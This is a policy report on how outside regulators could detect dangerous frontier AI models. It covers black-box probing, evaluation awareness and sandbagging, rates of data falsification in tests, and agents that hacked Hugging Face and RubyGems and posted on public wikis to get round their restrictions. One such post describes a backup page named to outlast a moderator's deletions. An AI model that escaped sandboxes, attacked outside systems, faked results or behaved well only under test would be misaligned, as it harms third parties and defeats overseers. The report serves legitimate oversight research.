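# What evidence could give an outside regulator reasonable grounds to suspect a dangerous AI model

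## The regulator's problem and the answers on offer

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, so nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, and lawmakers call these companies frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require them to assess how their models might cause severe harm and to report some of their findings to a public authority. In Europe that authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which has held enforcement powers since August 2026.

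An outside regulator has legal powers over the developer but usually no working access to the model. It can run routine checks that treat every company alike, and it can open a for-cause investigation when specific evidence points to one company or model. That evidence has to come from an external signal, meaning anything the regulator can learn about a model without seeing its internals or the developer's files. The question is which external signals give reasonable grounds, which are objective facts that would make a sensible official suspect a danger or a breach.

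### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how it performed on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. Outsiders cannot fill the gap by rebuilding the model, since training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they sell.

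Those internal systems are the hardest case. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by employees produces none of these signals. It may well be the riskier version, too. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside scrutiny with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

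Even after visible harm, a regulator can conclude less about the cause than the firm using the model or the company that made it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI assistant at a financial firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can go through its logs and the assistant's instructions. The model's maker can check whether anyone tampered with the training data. The regulator typically has only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and must infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with less confidence. If the maker has quietly updated the model since the incident, the regulator may not even be able to reproduce what happened.

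### The circle of access and evidence

Officials normally establish that the law covers an activity, then compel disclosure, and then judge compliance. Kwon and Casper argue that for internal models this process fails at the first step. Whether the law covers a model depends on facts such as its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it), its capabilities and its uses, but officials cannot compel a company to reveal those facts until they have shown that the law covers the model. Their strongest example is a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would entitle officials to code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request, but officials would have to know which company to ask. A company could run a powerful system in-house for years without taking part in evaluation, and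 on their reading only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

Litigants face the same circular problem in court. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call it a "Catch-22" because the party asking for evidence cannot justify the request without information that the other side holds, and the other side does not have to hand over anything until the request is justified. They examined 24 American disputes over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett* in New Jersey, the defence could point to a flaw in FST, a program that uses the same method. FST's code discarded weakly informative parts of the DNA evidence, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have found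 this flaw from descriptions of the method. The defence knew about it only because another court had ordered the release of FST's code in an earlier case, so one disclosure can help to justify another.

A regulator is better placed than a criminal defendant because frontier developers are few and mostly well known, New York's act requires the large ones to register, and European law requires little justification for a first demand for documents. But the regulator may still need evidence to get more evidence. The AI Office has more than one route from a company's documents to the model itself, and one of them is available only if the documents are "insufficient", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 92*. It is hard to tell that a file is incomplete without some idea of what is missing. In October 2026 the Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents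 had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Euronews reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that the Office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It would have had less to assess if the companies had disclosed nothing.

The access that outsiders do get may also be limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external inquiry into the OpenAI break-in. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

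### Capability, propensity and breach

It matters what the regulator suspects. A model has a dangerous capability if it can do something harmful when it tries or is asked to. It has a dangerous propensity if it tends to do harmful or unauthorised things without being asked. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The regulator may also suspect that the developer has breached a safety duty, whatever the model is like. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed compliance guide that developers can sign, distinguishes capabilities from propensities. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code's examples of capabilities include offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight, and its examples of propensities include "lawlessness".

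What a model can do is weak evidence of what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' safety scores with their standing on LMArena, a widely used ranking of general ability, and found a correlation of about 0.10, which means that one score accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the other. But a measure of a narrower ability, such as hacking skill, might track misconduct more closely.

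The distinction also affects how worried a regulator should be. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on deceptive AI, grants that a harmful capability is a risk even in a well-behaved model, but calls the risk "of a different order", because people can tell a compliant model what to do. The regulator would mostly want to know who can use a capable but compliant model and what safeguards restrict them, but with a disobedient model it would have to worry that the developer's own employees could lose control.

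Outside tests are better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It is even harder to test a model's propensity to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and in some experiments have performed below their ability, which is known as sandbagging. A model's good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

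A breach, by contrast, can come to light without anyone examining the model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group pointed out that the model had crossed the "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against misbehaviour that the framework attached to that threshold. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If the group was right, OpenAI broke the law whether or not the model ever misbehaved.

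Conversely, an agent may break into another company's servers, and so show that it can, without its developer having broken any rule. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers break-ins that happened during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Steps of increasing intrusion

Regulators usually act on a suspicion in steps rather than moving straight to a ban. They can begin with an informal question, as a coalition of American state attorneys general did in an August 2026 letter to OpenAI that cited press reports of the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They can then issue an information request, which is a legal demand for documents or answers, before seeking access to the model, searching the company's premises, and finally issuing an emergency order to restrict or withdraw the model. *How Much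 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as escalating in much this way, from documents, through an evaluation that can extend to source code, to measures as drastic as a recall. More intrusive steps generally need stronger grounds. Under European competition law, for example, officials may ask firms for information "whether or not they are suspected" of anything, in the words of a request reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's *Call My Bluff*, but they need "sufficiently serious indicia" of an infringement to justify a surprise inspection, as LexBlog explains.

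This arrangement partly eases what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early on thin evidence, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. If a regulator can send a letter on the basis of a weak signal, the reply may give it grounds for stronger action. That works when the reply is candid and there is time to wait for it. The AI Office sent its requests in October 2026, and Stanciuc reported on 6 December that it was still assessing the replies and that formal proceedings were possible that month or in January.

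### How to weigh a signal

The standard measure of a signal's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator receives a certain kind of employee complaint in 30% of cases where a model is dangerous and in 5% of cases where it is not, and that the odds of danger before the complaint were 1 to 20.

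If the chance of a complaint is 30% when a model is dangerous and 5% when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 6. A complaint then raises the odds of danger from 1:20 to 6:20, which is a rise in probability from about 5% to about 23%.

A 23% probability that a model is dangerous seems high enough to justify sending a letter but rather low for ordering a recall. A signal that is equally common among safe and dangerous models has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, however alarming it sounds.

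This report asks four questions about each kind of signal. The first is who can produce it, since a signal that depends on a handful of insiders may never come. The second is how often it is wrong, in each direction. In the invented example, a complaint appears for 5% of harmless models but fails to appear for 70% of dangerous ones, so the absence of a complaint would be only weak evidence that a model is harmless.

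A developer may also be able to suppress or fake the signal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies to banks, which tend to game their supervisors' stress tests, and suggests that the companies might have considerable leeway to manipulate what they share. Outsiders could find this manipulation difficult to detect. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. The detectors' success depended on access to the model's inner layers. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to the large language models that worry regulators.

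The last question is how quickly the evidence reaches the regulator. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its capabilities may have changed substantially, and a quarterly summary would describe an outdated version of the model.

### Where the evidence should come from

People who work on AI oversight disagree about which signals to rely on, though many would accept a mixture.

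- Academic auditors tend to favour tests of the public product, and Goyal and colleagues find that more data and computing power can sometimes make up for limited access to the model.
- Security investigators look for traces in other people's systems, where the records belong to somebody other than the developer.
- Advocates of whistleblower protection put their trust in employees and leaks, because insiders see models that nobody else can reach.
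- Supporters of compute records, among them *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would have governments watch large training runs and data centres, since a model's capabilities often become known only after training.
- Supporters of disclosure laws start from companies' own reports, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, defend a version they call "trust but verify", with outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers as a check on what companies publish.
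- Those who compare AI with nuclear power or medicines tend to think the search for grounds is a mistake, and that regulators should have standing access to the models whether or not they suspect anything.

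## Testing the public product from outside

The cheapest way for a regulator to learn about a model is to open an account like any other customer. Officials need no prior evidence of danger to buy a subscription, so they can use one to gather their first evidence. The company does not choose the questions or edit the answers, and it need not know that anyone is testing. Officials can put the same questions to every company's product, or use results from academics and campaign groups. Similarly, food inspectors buy samples from shops, and licensing officers send teenagers to try to buy alcohol. The tests also cover the product the public uses, including its safeguards, and if that product does harm, the company cannot defend it by pointing to good internal test results.

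### How a probe works

A tester has to begin with a harm specific enough to recognise, such as an AI agent attacking computers outside its assigned task, because nobody can test whether a model is dangerous in general. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested for this in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet's responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted outside systems, for example by using a false identity to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute could read the model's written reasoning, which a customer cannot, but these counts depend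 only on what the model did.

The wording of the prompts can greatly change the measured rate of misbehavior. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs. A tester who had tried only that version would have reported a rate of 0.4% instead of 12%. It makes sense to try many wordings and publish them, because the company will probably object first that nobody uses its product that way.

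Tests can produce tens of thousands of outputs, too many for people to read, so testers usually have another model grade them and check some by hand. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026), working for the research group AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini to label 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had posted publicly over eight days around the new year. Gemini found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and a hand check of 100 images gave similar results. A check that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is acceptable for a figure like 53% but far too large for a rare category. Bouchaud therefore looked through all of the roughly 400 images in which Gemini had detected somebody who looked 18 or younger, and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

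The last step is to compare the results with the developer's public statements. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a new test in which Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The British result does not refute this, because the two tests differ, and OpenAI cautions in the system card that the 0% result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. But someone who read only the announcement would not expect 60 attacks in 499 runs, and a regulator could fairly ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

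The tester will need good records if the company disputes the findings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping transcripts, times and the model's version number, though they note that outsiders still lack a reliable way to confirm which version answered them.

### How many clean runs are enough

Models choose their words partly at random, so one run settles little. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest p that n clean runs leave plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

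(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the misbehaviour is rarer than about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be reassuring, because if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would still misbehave a hundred times a day.

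An outside tester may need many runs to catch a model that misbehaves rarely. OpenAI reports that in a simulated research task, tested by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. At those rates, a tester would have a 95% chance of catching GPT-5.6 Sol falsifying data at least once in seven runs, but would need about 1,760 runs for the same chance with Astra. A tester who stopped after 100 runs of Astra would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

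The formula also applies only to the prompts the tester tried. Thousands of clean runs with the explicit version of the British institute's instructions would have given little evidence of how Astra behaves when the instructions are vague.

A bad result takes far fewer runs to establish, because one verified case proves that the behaviour is possible. The main danger here is a faulty grader. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 runs, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts.

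### What outputs alone can miss

An image of an undressed child is plainly harmful, but a false statement looks much like a true one. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an outsider loses by seeing only outputs. They trained detectors for three auditing tasks and varied each detector's size, query limit and access to the model's internals.

For the first task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and had the detectors estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The classifiers' outputs were nearly enough to estimate it. With reasonably large detectors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, since the gap is calculated from the outputs.

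Outputs alone were useless for the second task, spotting substituted responses. The paper scored detectors by how often they ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only outputs, detectors scored about 0.5, however many queries they used. Full access raised the score by about 0.19 on average, but detectors were still rather unreliable.

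The lie-detection task is closer to what a regulator would face, because it used four large language models, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset whose makers had told the models to lie in some conversations and to be truthful in others. On the same scale, detectors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to inner layers scored 0.90 on average. Detectors with access to one inner layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. An outsider with plenty of data can therefore come fairly close to an insider with little, but only for the kind of lie that the detectors were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data, and for one kind more access made detection worse. A regulator worried about an unfamiliar form of deception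 should not expect much from such detectors at any level of access.

A 2025 experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite is stronger evidence against outside testing. Researchers, most of them at Anthropic, secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. This is only one failure, and because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Still, it is a strong argument for giving regulators the power to compel deeper access, since a model with a hidden objective may behave well in nearly every conversation.

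### What an ordinary account cannot reach

An outsider cannot test a model that the company has not released. For example, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a recent article on attempts to test Anthropic's models, independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

Outside evaluators could test Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards interfered with the tests. When a prompt triggered them, evaluators got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis recorded this switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of general ability. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or accept the weaker model's answer, but neither choice measured what Fable 5 could do. The problem is probably worse for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, because safeguards exist to block those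 subjects.

OpenAI's most impressive hacking results likewise come from a version that most customers cannot use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test in which the model found and used two previously unknown security flaws, and explains that the results shown reflect a restricted form of access called Daybreak Blue. If the regulator wants to know what criminals can do with an ordinary subscription, the public product is the right one to test. But testing it will understate what the model could do for an employee, a thief who stole the weights or somebody who found a way round the safeguards.

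Testing may also break the company's terms of service, which often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards. An honest tester can lose their account or face legal threats. For this reason, Shayne Longpre and many co-authors asked AI companies in 2024 to promise a "safe harbor" for good-faith research. Companies can also withhold data. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025 to track tools that undress people in photographs. European law entitles qualified researchers to such data, but X refused, using wording it had also used to reject many other applicants. At the end of that year, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

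### Products that recognise a test

Even a tester with a good account and enough runs may be misled, because a product can behave differently when it is being tested. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads using portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but Californian officials retested them and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its next models, the company admitted that its software recognised the official test, partly from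 the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory.

The engineers never saw that software, but they found that results on the road differed from results in the laboratory. Regulators with the power to block sales could then insist on an explanation.

AI models can also recognise tests, even if nobody programmed them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that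 the awareness does not always appear in the written reasoning. An outside tester normally sees neither the internal representations nor the full reasoning, so cannot set aside the runs in which the model noticed the test.

Testers could make a test harder to recognise by giving the model ordinary work through ordinary accounts, much as the engineers tested cars on the road. OpenAI did something like this with 54,218 tasks from its own employees' past use. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs, far fewer than in Apollo's tests, but only 34 of the runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour. A model doing ordinary work seldom does anything alarming, whereas a diesel car produces nitrogen oxides on every mile. Testers can provoke more misbehaviour by tempting the model, but the scenario then looks more like a test.

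Evaluation awareness can also make a bad result weaker evidence of danger. In the British cybersecurity exercises, Astra often considered in its reasoning that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, those 60 attacks are much less worrying. The institute had not settled whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card. But it noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do, so a model's belief that it is in a test is not much of a safeguard.

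### The Grok investigation

Outsiders could examine Grok without designing a test, because X's users wrote the prompts and Grok posted its answers in public. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to classify a sample of 20,000 images and counted 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The group scaled these counts up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, which gave about three million sexualised images (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The two totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only women.

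The figure for children is much less certain. Scaling up 101 images gives about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. AI Forensics, which used its own definition and looked at a slightly different period, found 30 such images in a sample of the same size, or about 7,000 when scaled up. A regulator didn't need to resolve this difference before opening an investigation, because even the lowest estimate was far too high to dismiss as a few accidents.

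On 26 January 2026, less than four weeks after AI Forensics collected its images, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) gives as the reason that the risks "seem to have materialised". But the suspected breach mostly concerns what X did beforehand. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that X must assess and reduce the risks of its services, and that the Commission is also asking whether X sent it the special risk report that the law requires before a change as significant as adding Grok.

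X's own risk reports made the images more damaging to the company. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item", a rating anyone could compare with the images.

American officials have used public outputs in a similar way. Virginia and Oregon sued X and related companies on 23 November 2026. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that both lawsuits draw heavily on press investigations. Virginia alleges that X made misleading statements in January about having stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes, when users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. A tester with an account could have checked X's claim in an afternoon.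 The company that develops Grok replies that it acted promptly to tighten its protections.

Opening a case is much easier than finishing one. Vergnolle still treated the Commission's investigation as undecided on 3 December 2026. That same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

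Grok was also unusually easy to investigate, because its images appeared in public and anybody could see that each one was harmful. Most chatbots answer in private. If a model helped somebody plan a cyberattack, the exchange wouldn't appear on a public page, so officials would have to test the model with their own prompts.

### Which suspicions a probe can ground

A probe gives the best grounds for suspecting a breach when the product visibly breaks a specific public promise made by the developer. It can also establish a dangerous capability, since one example is enough to show that the model has it. A dangerous propensity is harder to show. The tester has to measure how often the behavior occurs, find it under several wordings and in realistic settings, and still allow for the chance that the model treated the test as a simulation. Evidence of a propensity would usually justify a request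 for the company's own test results, but not an order to withdraw the model. Probes provide almost no evidence about hidden objectives or unreleased models.

A bad result is stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe finds harmful behaviour in 40% of dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 2% of harmless ones, and that the prior odds of danger are 1 to 20. A bad result is then 20 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 20), so it raises the probability of danger from about 5% to 50%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 (60% divided by 98%) and lowers the probability only to about 3%.

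If the probe catches only 10% of dangerous models because of evaluation awareness, both results become weaker evidence. The bad result then has a ratio of 5, and the clean one has a ratio of about 0.9, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. The tester can make a bad result more reliable by rerunning the prompt and reading the transcripts. If that cuts false alarms from 2% to 0.2%, the ratio rises to 50. The same checks add little to a clean result, because there is no incident to examine. Companies will still want to quote a regulator's clean result as a clearance, so a regulator that publishes one should state the prompts, the number of runs and the product version tested.

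## Traces left in other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often over the internet. When an agent breaks into someone else's computer or posts on their website, the owner often has a record of it. Some investigators trust these records more than anything the developer publishes, because the developer cannot edit or withhold them. The records can also expose unreleased models, and they concern real systems, whereas a test may only simulate them. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up an incident when the evidence was already on dozens of public websites.

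The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI's agents. In one, the victim noticed a serious attack within days but could not tell who was behind it. In the other, a moderator took the agents' messages for spam, and nobody outside OpenAI recognised them for almost three months.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems and spent a weekend moving through them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Staff used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days.

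Hugging Face concluded from the log that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but could not tell whose agents they were. The company wrote that it did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both suggestions fit a criminal using AI as a tool. The agents were in fact OpenAI's, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. They broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

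A regulator who read the notice on 16 July would therefore have had good grounds to suspect that some model had a dangerous capability, but no grounds to suspect OpenAI. The regulator also could not have told whether the model had a dangerous propensity or was obeying a criminal, because the break-in would look much the same to the victim.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. By then it had missed several warnings, which it describes in a technical report published that August. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, and they decided they did not need to stop it.

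Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI's investigators to Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own records. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

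Hugging Face's records showed what had happened, but OpenAI's records were also needed to establish who had done it. Hugging Face might have identified the source alone, since its log contained the name of an internal OpenAI server. A regulator with that log could reasonably have sent OpenAI an information request, because an outsider would have had little reason to know the server's name, let alone plant it.

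The known scale of the breach grew for weeks. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. At the end of July, Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) reported that the agents had also used the systems of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Modal said its own platform was unharmed. OpenAI's August report added that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. It also said that two models had taken part and that the main one was a research prototype never intended for release.

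No victim could have identified that prototype or seen that OpenAI's agents were also attacking OpenAI. The agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Messages on a German wiki

The Hugging Face breach prompted four researchers to look for other agents on the internet. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, worked with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. As Willison recounts, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted internet access might still be able to write on. Its suggestions included early wikis, which any visitor can edit. In late August the researchers found DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers.

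DseWiki was almost abandoned, with 20 edits in ten years, according to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026). Then, from 24 May 2026, thousands of messages appeared from users who called themselves agents. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts in all. Press reports give different totals, and *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) explains why: about 17,000 of the posts were on DseWiki and the rest were on other sites, while Reuters used a more cautious figure of over 15,000 edits.

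The agents were answering timed research questions, and were supposed to read the web but not post on it. They used the wiki to swap answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June one of them observed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

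Four pieces of evidence pointed to OpenAI. The weakest was that about half of the users had chosen names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can enter such a name on a wiki.

The network addresses were somewhat better evidence. About 98.5% of the suspected edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other organisations. To use invented figures, if OpenAI would run such agents on Azure half the time and other possible culprits would do so a fifth of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2.5. That would raise a 9% probability that OpenAI was responsible to only 20%.

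The researchers also found requests from the service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages. The requests show that somebody was using an OpenAI product, but a member of the public can cause the same traffic by asking ChatGPT to open a page.

The best evidence came from visitors to the wiki, whose addresses the site logs publicly. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited on 21 June, before the public knew about the wiki's new use, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The agents' edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. An outsider would find it hard to fake visits from OpenAI's addresses. The visits alone show only that OpenAI's staff knew about the site, but the sudden stop suggests that they could also switch the agents off, which would have been hard if the agents belonged to someone else.

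The researchers still had no proof. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the link to OpenAI as an educated guess at the time of publication.

Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, also cites two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. Reuters did not say whether its sources worked at OpenAI, though Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes them as employees.

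The story and the researchers' report both appeared on Friday 4 September. OpenAI confirmed on Saturday that the agents were its own (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). On Monday the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but did not say when, so it is unclear whether the Commission heard first from the company or from the press.

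### More sites and earlier attacks

The researchers published their data, and other people used it to look for the same agents elsewhere. Within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had told his own AI agent to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. Five days after the first story, Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many of these investigators had matched text from the wiki with identical text on other sites, or looked for questions so obscure that few people would ask them, such as questions about cancer rates in Iowa.

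Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, had found at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had found 18, and Von Arx's group had found 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company. A regulator should therefore treat such a list as leads.

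A much more serious lead came from RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May a member of its security team announced a "major malicious attack". Somebody had uploaded hundreds of packages, and RubyGems suspended new registrations. Nobody publicly connected this with OpenAI until 11 September, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, argued from the packages alone that internal OpenAI agents had written them. They found that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys, but could not tell whether they had succeeded.

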